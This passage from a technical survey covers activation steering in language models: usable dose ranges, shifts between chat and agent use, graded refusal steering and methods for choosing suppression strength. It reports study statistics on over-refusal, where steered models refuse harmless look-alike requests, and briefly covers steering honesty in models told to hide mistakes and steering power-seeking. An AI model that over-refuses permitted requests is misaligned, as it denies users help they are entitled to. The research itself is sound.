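A behavior can have a threshold without having a usable range, because the text may break down before the behavior appears. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for usable ranges across 150 concepts, from writing with emojis to answering like a lawyer. They steered three small models on the same 50 prompts for every concept, using difference-of-means vectors at 45 strengths and vectors built from probe weights at 18, which produced 1.42 million answers.

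GPT-5-nano sorted the answers into three classes. Under-steered answers lack the concept, successful answers contain it and still address the prompt coherently, and over-steered answers no longer address the prompt coherently. These labels agreed well with human judgments on a sample of 600 answers. The researchers left out cases in which the unsteered answer already showed the concept. The table shows the share of successful answers.

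| Model and vector | All concepts | Formatting and wording | Tone and way of explaining | Persona, topic and framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B, difference of means | 18.7% | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, probe | 10.7% | 6.9% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, difference of means | 22.2% | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, probe | 23.2% | 14.7% | 29.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, difference of means | 16.1% | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
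| Llama 3.2 3B, probe | 18.4% | 10.4% | 24.5% | 21.8% |

Under-steering and over-steering together made up 77% to 89% of the answers. As the strength increased, under-steering became steadily rarer and over-steering more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. These percentages include answers at strengths that were obviously too low or too high, but the success rate for all concepts combined stayed low at every strength.

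The threshold differs partly because concepts need different steering strengths. Some went from under-steered to over-steered within a narrow band, while others changed gradually and had a wider usable range. Prompts also mattered, but less than concepts.

Formatting did worst in Fan and colleagues' study, whereas Bas and Novak found that some formatting traits kept gaining from stronger steering. Scoring probably explains much of the difference, because Fan and colleagues counted only coherent answers as successes. Some of their formatting concepts were also very strict, such as writing exactly three bullet points, and a constant push toward bullet points gives a model no signal to stop after the third.

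### Can early activations predict the outcome?

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the outcome can be predicted from a model's activations before it finishes its answer. They let the steered model write up to six tokens, ran the same text through the unsteered model, and compared the activations at several layers. They then trained a classifier of many small decision trees to predict which of the three classes the full answer would be in.

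The classifier's scores are macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight and is 1 for perfect predictions. For difference-of-means vectors, it scored about 0.80 on new prompts for concepts in its training data and 0.69 to 0.72 on 30 new concepts. Probe vectors were somewhat harder to predict, with scores of 0.68 to 0.74 on training concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on new ones.

The right dose depends on the concept. A simpler classifier, given only the steering strength and the length of the vector, scored 0.68 to 0.78 on familiar concepts but only 0.52 to 0.64 on new ones when tested with difference-of-means vectors. The dose is therefore much less informative when the classifier hasn't already learned how a concept responds, though the activations supply some of the missing information.

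For difference-of-means vectors, more than three-quarters of the classifier's predictive information came from the first two tokens. The direction the activations had moved mattered more than the distance. The classifier correctly identified 87–93% of over-steered answers, but it misclassified 20–37% of successful answers as under-steered. Early activations therefore show more reliably that a dose is too strong than whether it is strong enough.

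### The same model in chat and as an agent

A model may need a different dose when it works as an agent. Pinto steered models toward refusal both in ordinary chat and in a loop where the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. Both settings used the same task wording, but the loop's instructions and tool descriptions made the prompt three to five times as long. Pinto used about 200 prompts per model and fitted a curve to the rate of coherent refusals in each setting.

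| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | +21% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | −1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% |

The small change in Qwen 2.5 3B is compatible with no change. Of the other changes, the increase in Llama is the least certain. When Pinto used a stricter rule that excluded the highest doses, the estimated increase grew from 1.0 to 1.4, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 1.59, which just includes zero. The evidence that some models need a smaller dose as agents is therefore stronger than the evidence that others need a larger one.

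A shift in the midpoint helps explain why Qwen 2.5 7B looked more sensitive as an agent at some doses and less sensitive at others. Suppose a model's midpoints are 33 in chat and 20.6 as an agent, and both curves are equally steep. Without steering, the model never refuses in chat but refuses 10% of the time as an agent. Strong steering makes it refuse every time in both settings, so it can add 100 percentage points in chat but only 90 for the agent. With a steepness of k = 0.3, the increases are:

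| Dose | Added refusals in chat | Added refusals as an agent | Agent effect divided by chat effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 points | 41 points | 21 |
| 30 | 29 points | 85 points | 2.9 |
| 40 | 89 points | 90 points | 1.0 |
| 50 | 99 points | 90 points | 0.9 |

At a dose of 20, the agent seems far more sensitive, and at 50 it seems slightly less so. In Pinto's data, the ratio for Llama changed in the opposite direction, from 0.07 at one dose to 1.11 at another. Two ratios can also look alike when the midpoints have moved in opposite directions. The ratio was 1.00 for Llama at a dose of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen 2.5 7B at a dose of 53, so steering seems to carry over almost perfectly in both models at those doses.

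Comparing whole curves also has a risk, because incoherent output can produce a false midpoint, as happened with OLMo 2 7B, which Pinto excluded. As an agent, the model gave coherent answers only 23% of the time at a dose of 30 and about 1% of the time at 43. Pinto's procedure discards incoherent answers, which left no chat answers and only two agent answers at 43. Two answers were too few to estimate the uncertainty, and a flaw in the fitting code then treated the result at that dose as one of the most certain. Without the exclusion, OLMo would have had the largest increase in the study.

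### Which causes have researchers tested?

The starting strength of the behavior is the best-supported cause of a shift in the midpoint. Bigelow and colleagues changed this strength directly by adding examples to the prompt, and their equation predicted the results well. Tan and colleagues instead added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Behaviors that were easy to steer without these instructions were usually still easy to steer with them, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly, but the correlations between the difference in behavior and the success of the transfer were weak (−0.26 and −0.46).

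Tan and colleagues measured slopes. A change in b moves the midpoint without changing the slope, so the weak relationship isn't evidence against the starting strength as a cause of different thresholds.

The evidence for vector quality as an explanation is more mixed. Braun built vectors for each behavior from seven types of training prompt, which combined instructions, examples and answers differently. The vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they worked about equally well on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. Their effects on individual prompts were much less consistent, and for some pairs of vectors these effects were negatively correlated. Rewriting the training prompts may therefore change which prompts steering works poorly on without making a behavior easier to steer overall.

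Researchers have shown that behaviors can become entangled, but not how much this moves the threshold. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering a fine-tuned model toward one behavior also brought out another. In Qwen 3.5 9B without that fine-tuning, the other behavior stayed at 0% at every layer and coefficient tested. Entanglement can therefore come from training, and a dose that is safe for one version of a model may have side effects in the next. Tan and colleagues came closer to testing the effect on dose. They found letter biases that changed the slope, but they didn't measure midpoints.

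Context clearly matters, but it is less clear why. Pinto tested three explanations for the shift between chat and agents:

- Activations were 9–14% smaller in the agent setting, so the same coefficient was a relatively larger push. This would lower the midpoint by about the same percentage in every model. It can't explain the increase in Llama or a fall as large as 37% in Qwen 2.5 7B.
- The unsteered activations already pointed partly toward or away from refusal, and by different amounts in the two settings. For Llama, this predicted a midpoint about 40% lower as an agent, when the measured one was 21% higher.
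- The same coefficient moved Llama's activations 19% further in the agent setting than in chat. This should also have lowered the midpoint.

Another possibility is that the vectors worked differently in agents because Pinto had built them from chat prompts. For one model, Pinto rebuilt the vector from agent prompts, and the agent still needed a smaller dose than chat in all 20 comparisons. Many of these comparisons share data, so they are weaker evidence than 20 independent tests would be.

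The starting strength of refusal could still explain part of the shift. Pinto's chat prompt included an instruction that encouraged the model to comply, but the agent prompt didn't. This should make refusal harder to induce in chat, which fits the lower agent midpoints in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma but not the higher agent midpoint in Llama. A fairer comparison would use the same instruction in both settings, or adjust the prompts until the unsteered refusal rates match.

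Nobody can yet predict these shifts reliably. Before testing Gemma, Pinto used a measure that had ranked all the earlier cases correctly to predict that Gemma's midpoint would be higher when the model acted as an agent. The midpoint was 38% lower.

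## Can the strength of refusal be set by degrees?

Developers can raise a model's refusal rate by degrees, but this usually makes the model refuse more harmless requests too. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it usually happens because the request resembles a harmful one. An intermediate setting affects different prompts differently.

Researchers disagree about what counts as refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, counts answers that redirect the user to another topic. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) separates refusing to give harmful help from refusing to engage with a person in distress. A model can refuse to give harmful help and still engage with the person, so a single refusal rate may hide the difference that matters most to the user.

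### Why one dial moves both rates

A steering vector for refusal raises the log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Suppose a dose adds 2 to the log-odds for every request:

| Request | Chance of refusal before | Chance of refusal after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 88% | 98% |
| Harmless, but looks harmful | 12% | 50% |
| Ordinary | 0.2% | 1.8% |

The model already refused the harmful request almost every time, so the request that only looks harmful gains far more refusals. A uniform push also keeps the requests in the same order, from least to most likely to be refused, so it makes the model more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

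He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered two small Qwen 3 models toward refusal and tested them on XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that look dangerous. In the 4-billion-parameter model, steering raised refusal of dangerous requests from 68.5% to 95.0%, but it also raised refusal of harmless ones from 3.2% to 51.6%. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the increases were smaller, from 59.5% to 76.0% for dangerous requests and from 4.4% to 9.6% for harmless ones.

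He and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which probably misses many. *Look Before You Steer* compared a similar keyword counter with an independent judge and found that the counter caught only 57.5% of refusals, missing answers that objected to a request without using a stock phrase.

### Curves for eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed curves, from steering Gemma 2 9B along 11 refusal directions. Seven come from safety and content policy, such as refusing to write hate speech, help with crimes or give unqualified professional advice. The other four come from requests that the model lacks the ability to fulfill, that treat it as a person, that are incomplete, or that have no definite answer.

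Joad and colleagues computed each direction as a difference of means, scaled them all to the same length, and tested them on the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose half of the harmless prompts from those the unsteered model had refused, so over-refusal is much more common here than in ordinary use. The table averages the results within each of the two groups of directions.

| Dose | Safety directions: harmful prompts refused | Safety directions: harmless prompts refused | Other directions: harmful prompts refused | Other directions: harmless prompts refused |
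|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 24% | 93% | 22% |
| 30 | 98% | 65% | 94% | 39% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 63% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 93% |

At a dose of 10, the model already refuses nearly all harmful prompts, so higher doses mostly increase over-refusal. The model made the right decision on 83–87% of prompts at a dose of 10, depending on the direction, but on only 50–55% at 100, close to the 50% it would score by refusing everything.

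The start of the curve is uncertain. Joad and colleagues state that both rates are 50% without steering because of how they chose the prompts. If so, a dose of 10 roughly halved over-refusal, the opposite of what a refusal vector should do. In a similar sweep on Llama 3 8B, they measured unsteered rates of 44% for harmful prompts and 26% for harmless ones, so Gemma's true starting rates may also differ from 50%.

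In the Llama sweep, most of the change in refusal happened between doses of 1 and 2.5. The threshold should be in that range, but the published results include no doses within it. A dose of 1 raised the average refusal rate across the 11 directions only from 44% to 55% for harmful prompts and from 26% to 31% for harmless ones. At 2.5, the rates were 95% and 94%. These figures need some caution because the accuracies reported for the lower doses don't match the refusal rates beside them.

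### Why the directions look alike at high doses

At high doses, the directions look alike because a refusal rate can't exceed 100%. In Gemma, interpolation between the tested doses gives 50% over-refusal at a dose of about 23 for the safety directions and about 44 for the others. At a dose of 100, both groups are well past the steep part of their curves, so comparing them there doesn't show this nearly twofold difference.

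The slower directions may point only partly toward whatever triggers refusal. Their cosine similarity with the direction for refusing to help with crimes is between 0.40 and 0.57, so a push of 60 along one of them moves the activation only 24 to 34 units along the crime direction. This fits the averages, since the slower group's over-refusal at 60 (63%) is close to the safety group's at 30 (65%). But Joad and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it can't be complete, because a push of 30 along the professional-advice direction produced 82% over-refusal, compared with 66% for the crime direction.

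They attribute the similar effects to the many sparse-autoencoder features that the directions share. When they listed the 1,000 features at layer 20 most closely associated with each of the 11 kinds of refusal, 893 features appeared on every list.

The choice of direction also affects the reasons a model gives for refusing. When Gemma was steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, its refusals all cited its own limitations. Along the professional-advice direction, they all cited safety or ethics. Under steering along the direction for incomplete requests, the model responded "I can't understand what you're saying" to a clear question about stealing from an old lady. A developer who increases refusal with the wrong vector may therefore get a model that refuses when it should but gives a misleading reason.

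### Why strength needs a reference point

A refusal setting has no stable meaning until someone chooses a reference point as well as a direction. The affine method that Marshall and colleagues proposed in 2024 therefore sets the activation's component along the refusal direction to

c(α) = c₋ + α(c₊ − c₋)

Here c₋ is the average component on harmless prompts and c₊ is the average on harmful ones. The formula is "affine" because it has a constant term, c₋, as well as a term that grows with α.

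Suppose these averages are 10 and 30, and a borderline prompt has a component of 18. With α = 0.5, additive steering adds 10 to each prompt's component, which moves a typical harmless prompt to 20, the borderline prompt to 28 and a typical harmful prompt to 40. The affine method sets all three to 20.

Giving prompts the same component doesn't give them the same chance of refusal, because the rest of the activation still differs. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are −3 + 6α, plus 1 for harmful prompts and minus 1 for harmless ones:

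| Setting α | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The two kinds of prompt are equally far apart in log-odds at every setting, but the difference is obvious only in the middle. Saturation alone could therefore explain why Marshall and colleagues found the curves closest together just outside the range from 0 to 1. They suggest that the remaining difference between prompts comes from flawed steering vectors or information about refusal that their edit doesn't erase.

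Later work has mostly refined the scale rather than solved this problem. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) uses settings from −1 to 1, with 0 halfway between the two averages. Applying the edit twice has the same effect as applying it once, because the setting specifies an end point rather than an amount of change. *MidSteer* (2026) adds a strength setting to more general affine edits, which can replace one concept with another. At a strength of 1, the new concept should be as strong as the old one was, and at lower strengths it should be weaker.

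A single direction may also be too simple a description of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five directions together didn't fully capture refusal in general contexts in either of the two models tested.

### What does half-strength refusal mean?

A 50% refusal rate can come from refusing a fixed half of requests, refusing at random or giving partial answers.

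With refusal tokens, a developer could choose whether a model refuses a fixed set of requests or refuses at random. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to begin each answer with a token that marks it as a refusal or a response. The developer can then make the model refuse whenever the probability of the refusal token exceeds a cutoff. Suppose this probability is 0.4 for one request and 0.6 for another. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model always tries to answer the first and refuse the second. If it samples the token instead, it chooses refusal 40% of the time for the first and 60% for the second. Random refusal offers little protection against repeated attempts, since five tries at a 50% refusal rate give a 97% chance of at least one answer.

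Models without any steering mostly make consistent decisions, but borderline requests produce a mixture. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful requests and sampled 20 answers to each, using four temperatures. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 72–82% of requests received the same label all 20 times. Three of the unstable requests to Llama 3.1 8B had these results:

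| Request | Refused | Partly answered | Fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted content | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| Harmful instructions | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| A copyrighted passage | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The model refused the last request exactly half the time, but most of its other answers were only partial. So the same request can produce both random refusals and partial answers. Some of the variation is probably noise from the judge, since two judge models disagreed on about 11% of labels. Larsen also didn't steer the models. Still, a dose that brings more requests close to their midpoints should make more of them behave like these borderline cases.

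Even people find it hard to decide whether a partial answer is a refusal. Three researchers on Joad's team disagreed on about 11% of the XSTest answers they labeled. In one such case, the model said it couldn't give specific pest control advice because it was an AI, then offered general information about bed bugs. The classifier used for the refusal curves counted this as a refusal. Some apparent over-refusals may therefore be answers that a user would find helpful.

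The wording of a refusal can change gradually while the decision stays the same. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B with a vector built from harmful requests as it responded to ten prompts about its own instructions. A dose of 1 equals the average difference between harmful and ordinary prompts along the vector. The table shows how often safety phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" appeared.

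| Dose | Safety phrases per 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 |
| 1 | 7.11 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 |
| 2 | 10.37 |

Random vectors of the same size gave counts between 1.13 and 2.16, and the refusal rate stayed above 80% throughout. The dose changed the tone of the refusals by degrees, but not how much the model helped. The list of phrases also includes "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the count peaked at a dose of 1 and then fell as the text became incoherent.

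Khindkar and Povarova also separated formal refusals from deflections, which change the subject or the framing without openly declining. Without steering, 65% of Gemma's answers to questions about itself were formal refusals and 35% were deflections. When they weakened refusal of these questions, the lost formal refusals most often became deflections. The number of formal refusals could therefore fall substantially while the model revealed little more than before.

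Setting refusal to half strength may not produce softer refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 90% of models' refusals were explicit, only 3% began with an explanation, and none of the models hedged. If a model rarely refuses gently, weakening its usual refusal may only make it refuse less often.

### Using more than one dial

Developers who want softer refusals can control helpfulness separately from refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses one vector for refusing and another for offering constructive alternatives. The refusal vector starts at full strength and weakens as the model writes, while the alternatives vector strengthens. At a quarter of the maximum answer length, the refusal vector has fallen to half its initial strength and the alternatives vector has risen to 1.5 times its initial strength. This way, the model can decline clearly and then say something useful.

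Separate controls can also raise one kind of refusal with little effect on harmless requests. Jain and colleagues trained one version of their model with a different marker for each of five kinds of refusal. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1 for two of these kinds raised their refusal rates from 85% to 90% and from 86% to 94%, while over-refusal rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. In the version with a single refusal marker, the same cutoff raised over-refusal from 13.3% to 22.8%.

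*Steering to Say No* (2026) makes the dose depend on the request. In models that handle both images and text, it strengthens refusal only when a request falls outside the permitted scope. It scores the result with

score = 2 × R × (1 − O) / (R + 1 − O)

where R is the rate of correct refusals and O is the rate of over-refusal. A model that refuses everything scores 0, although it would be right half the time on a balanced test. At a dose of 60, the safety directions in Gemma made the right decision on about 51% of prompts, but by this measure they would score only about 0.03.

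## How should suppression strength be chosen?

Developers should choose a suppression strength by measuring its effects on their own model, since the right strength depends on the behavior, the prompts and the setting. The basic method is to find the strength at which the output breaks down and then search below it. Several newer rules vary the strength from token to token. Some beat the best constant strength, but most still have a strength parameter that someone has to tune.

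### Which unit should the dose use?

The same raw steering coefficient has different effects in different layers and models, because activations differ in length. Suppose typical activations have a length of 10 at one layer and 20 at another, and both are at right angles to the steering vector. Adding a steering vector of length 5 turns the shorter activation by 27° and the longer one by only 14°. If the added vector is instead half as long as the typical activation at each layer, both turn by 27°.

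Setting suppression strength as a fraction of the typical activation length works best when lengths vary little within a layer. In the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models, lengths usually vary by 10–15% around the average, so the average describes most tokens fairly well. Activation lengths vary much more in Gemma.

Even activations of equal length can end up at different angles to the steering vector after the same push, because they start at different angles. After a push of 5, an activation of length 10 that began at 90° to the steering vector is at 63°, while one that began at 60° is at 41°. To give both the same final angle, the dose must be specified as that angle rather than as the length of the push.

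| Unit of dose | The same for every token | Can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | The vector added | How far the activation turns, its final angle and its length |
| Fraction of typical length | The push, relative to an average activation at that layer | The same things, but doses are easier to compare across layers and models |
| Angle of rotation | How far the activation turns | The final angle, and the length, which each activation keeps from before |
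| Final angle | The angle to the steering vector | How far the activation turns, and its length |

Angles are a natural unit for suppression strength because the direction of an activation carries nearly all the information about a concept. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, simple classifiers detected sentiment and toxicity about as well after researchers rescaled every activation to the same length as they did before. Classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. A final angle of 90° between the activation and the concept's direction is the same as full ablation, because the activation then has no component along that direction.

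Length still affects the quality of the text. Suppose an activation of length 10 starts at right angles to the steering vector and must be moved to about 46° from it. Rotation keeps the length at 10 but shrinks the part that represents everything besides the concept from 10 to 7.1. Adding 9.8 along the steering vector reaches the same angle and leaves that part at 10, so the activation grows to 14. In experiments that matched the angles, rotation changed behavior more at low doses, but addition did less damage to fluency and general knowledge. At high doses, rotation also produced better text when researchers let the activations grow. Papers should therefore report both the angle and the change in length, because a single number doesn't fully describe a dose.

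### Finding a dose in two steps

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the dose at which the output degenerates, then searching lower doses for the largest effect within a quality budget. Suppose a developer wants a model to flatter users less and will accept a 10% loss of coherence. If the coherence score starts at 95, it must stay above 85.5. Doses in this example are fractions of the typical activation length.

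| Dose | Sweep | Answers with flattery | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coarse | 98% | 95 |
| 0.1 | Coarse | 88% | 95 |
| 0.16 | Fine | 69% | 93 |
| 0.18 | Fine | 60% | 93 |
| 0.2 | Coarse | 50% | 92 |
| 0.22 | Fine | 40% | 91 |
| 0.24 | Fine | 31% | 90 |
| 0.28 | Fine | 17% | 88 |
| 0.32 | Fine | 8% | 85 |
| 0.4 | Coarse | 2% | 78 |
| 0.8 | Coarse | 0% | 12 |

The coarse sweep doubles the dose at each step. At 0.8, flattery is absent only because the text is gibberish. The strongest coarse dose that meets the coherence limit is 0.2, which leaves flattery in half the answers. In the fine sweep, 0.28 also meets the limit and lowers flattery to 17% of answers, while 0.32 narrowly fails to meet it.

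A developer who wants to halve the flattery instead of minimizing it has to choose among doses around 0.2, where a step of 0.02 changes the rate by about 10 percentage points. With 100 answers per dose, a measured rate of 50% also has a margin of error of about 10 points, so fitting a curve through all the doses helps. The developer should then test the chosen dose on new prompts, because it may have scored best partly by luck.

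The amount of quality loss allowed can matter as much as the search for a dose. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) keeps at least 90% of the normal coherence score. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) accepts a loss of up to 20% on a test of general knowledge. In the example, allowing a 20% loss would lower the minimum coherence score to 76, allow a dose of 0.4 and reduce flattery to 2%.

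Sometimes no dose is good enough. With the Eiffel Tower feature, the model stopped writing fluently at about the dose where the tower first appeared in its answers. The developer should also repeat the sweep in each setting where the model will be used, since midpoints moved by up to 38% between chat and agent use. Fan and colleagues' classifier might reduce the compute these sweeps need by stopping over-steered answers after a few tokens.

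### Moving activations to a target value

Instead of giving every token the same push, a developer can move only the activations that look wrong. Herbster and colleagues train a classifier to separate, for example, honest from dishonest answers. Let ρ be an activation's component along the honesty direction and m the classifier's boundary. They propose two rules for activations with ρ below m:

target rule: ρ ← μ + ασ

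mirror rule: ρ ← ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the component for honest answers, and α is the suppression strength. Both rules leave activations above m unchanged.

Suppose the boundary is 10 and the target is 20. The target rule moves activations of 4 and 9.9 to 20 but leaves 10.1 unchanged. The rule therefore has a jump of its own at the boundary, where a tiny difference in activation can decide whether it gets a large push. With α = 1, the mirror rule moves 4 to 16 and 9.9 to 10.1, so activations near the boundary hardly change.

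Herbster and colleagues tested these rules on models whose system prompts told them to hide a mistake or be dismissive toward someone in distress. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B at each rule's best layer and strength. With a good system prompt and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

| Rule | Honesty | MMLU under honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU under compassion steering |
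|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82% | 25 | 82% |
| Constant push | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 66% | 75 | 78% |
| Mirror | 62 | 79% | 71 | 82% |

The mirror rule preserved far more general knowledge than the constant push but changed the behavior less. A weaker constant push would also have done less damage, so the table doesn't show which method does less damage at the same level of honesty. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the constant push was the best of the three for honesty and the worst for compassion.

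The new rules' clearer advantage is that they are easier to tune. The constant push got much worse after small changes in the layer or coefficient, while the new rules worked over a wider range, though they still need tuning. The best target value for honesty was 36 standard deviations above the honest average, far from that of a typical honest answer. That standard deviation comes from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. The target rule also damaged Llama's general knowledge because the classifier placed many ordinary tokens on the dishonest side of the boundary.

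### Setting the strength for each token or prompt

The best evidence that a varying dose can beat a tuned constant comes from Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*. They train a classifier on toxic and harmless sentences and use its output to scale the push for each token:

h ← h + g(h)λv

Here g(h) is the estimated probability that the activation comes from toxic text, and λ is the overall strength. With λ = 2, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 1.8, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.1. The classifier needs only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences.

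To compare this rule with constant steering, the researchers varied the overall strength of each method. They then chose the least toxic result for which perplexity rose by no more than 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 3%. The table shows output toxicity when both methods used a difference-of-means vector.

| Model | No steering | Constant strength | Strength set per token |
|---|---|---|---|
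| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The improvement is 1 to 5 percentage points, and it is more convincing than most results in this area because both methods had the same budget. Per-token scaling also improved two other steering methods in all three models.

Much of the benefit probably comes from leaving ordinary text alone. In a separate demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. Constant steering turned the opening of a story about an old man into a passage about computer code, while the per-token version continued the story. But on a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, one per-token version avoided mentioning bananas by producing nonsense about text files. Scaling the dose limits where damage occurs, but it can still be serious when the concept is present.

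The classifier adds its own S-shaped curve because its probability can rise steeply near the boundary between toxic and harmless text. Two similar tokens on either side of that boundary could therefore get quite different doses, although the dose changes more smoothly than under the target rule.

The same approach works in an image model. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered it to blur images of bananas and five other subjects. Constant steering blurred every image, whereas scaled steering mostly blurred those with the chosen subject. Scaled steering usually blurred the whole picture instead of just the banana.

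The evidence for setting the dose once per prompt is weaker. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, draw coefficients from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the similarity between the prompt's concept and the steering vector. They try several of these coefficients and measure how much each changes the logits. Reported accuracy on forced-choice questions rose by 7 to 38 percentage points over the baseline, depending on the model. But a method that tries several doses on each prompt has an advantage over a single constant, even if the similarity score contributes nothing.

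### Steering only the first tokens

A developer can also limit the dose by steering for a shorter time. Zhu and Zhu add the vector at the last token of the prompt and sometimes also for a few tokens after it. In one example, steering only that last token led a model to write "Sorry" and continue with a refusal. The first words of an answer become part of the context and can influence the rest.

The researchers tested this on four models with five tasks: refusal, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the answer to a math problem. Steering for one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to general ability, though continuous steering sometimes had a stronger effect. Early steering even influenced the format of final answers that came after long reasoning.

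A shorter intervention may need a stronger push. If several tokens each get a push of strength λ, Zhu and Zhu estimate that steering only token j has a similar effect on one attention head when its strength is

β = λ(Σaᵢ)/aⱼ

where aᵢ is the attention that the head pays to token i, and the sum covers all the steered tokens. Suppose four tokens get a push of 0.1, and their attention weights are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Steering only the token with a weight of 0.3 would require a strength of 0.2. When the researchers replaced steering on 128 tokens with steering on one, this formula gave the closest match among the strengths they tried. It matches the output of an attention head, though, and the strength that best controls behavior may be different.

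The comparison with continuous steering also used widely spaced doses of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. In the flattery example, 0.1 does little and 0.8 produces gibberish, so such a sweep would miss every useful dose. Continuous steering may have looked worse partly because its usable range fell between two of the doses tested.

The effect of a dose also depends on whether it is applied to the prompt. In Herbster and colleagues' experiment, a constant push on all tokens raised Llama's honesty score to 75, but the same push on only the answer tokens raised it to 38. The last prompt token may therefore be especially effective to steer. Yap's autonomy vector similarly had no significant effect at low doses when it was active only while the model was writing.

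### Following a curved path

Steering in a straight line can push activations into regions that the model doesn't normally use. For example, some models represent the days of the week around a circle. A straight push from Monday toward Thursday cuts across the middle, where there are no days, while a curved path could follow the circle.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses kernel PCA to map activations into a space where a curved path becomes straight. The method takes a step of size α in that space, maps the result back approximately, and restores the part of the activation that the mapping left out. The table compares this method with a straight difference-of-means vector in two small models. It shows the increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points, for the first four behaviors, and the increase in a judge model's score out of 100 for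 the others.

| Behavior | Phi 3.5 mini, straight | Phi 3.5 mini, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humor | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
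| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curved steering did better on seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but on only three of the eight that used written answers. In Llama, it was much worse for humor and rudeness.

The largest gains may partly reflect a difference in dose. Raval and colleagues scaled each steering direction to length one in its own space, so the same α can mean a much larger push for one method than for the other. Straight steering barely affected Phi's choices, as we would expect if its dose was too low. Raval and colleagues also report the strongest effect without a coherence limit, and a model's multiple-choice answers can shift because the model is degraded rather than because steering had the intended effect. A fairer test would hold both methods to the same limit on quality loss. Curved steering needs thousands of examples to learn its space, so it is a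 poor first choice for most developers.

### Suppressing only what belongs to the concept

A dose can also depend on how likely each part of an activation is to represent the unwanted concept. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, call their version Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities. For each neuron, meaning one number in the activation, they measure which values are common for each concept. They then multiply the neuron's value x by 1 − π(x), where

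π(x) = f_target(x) / Σ f_c(x)

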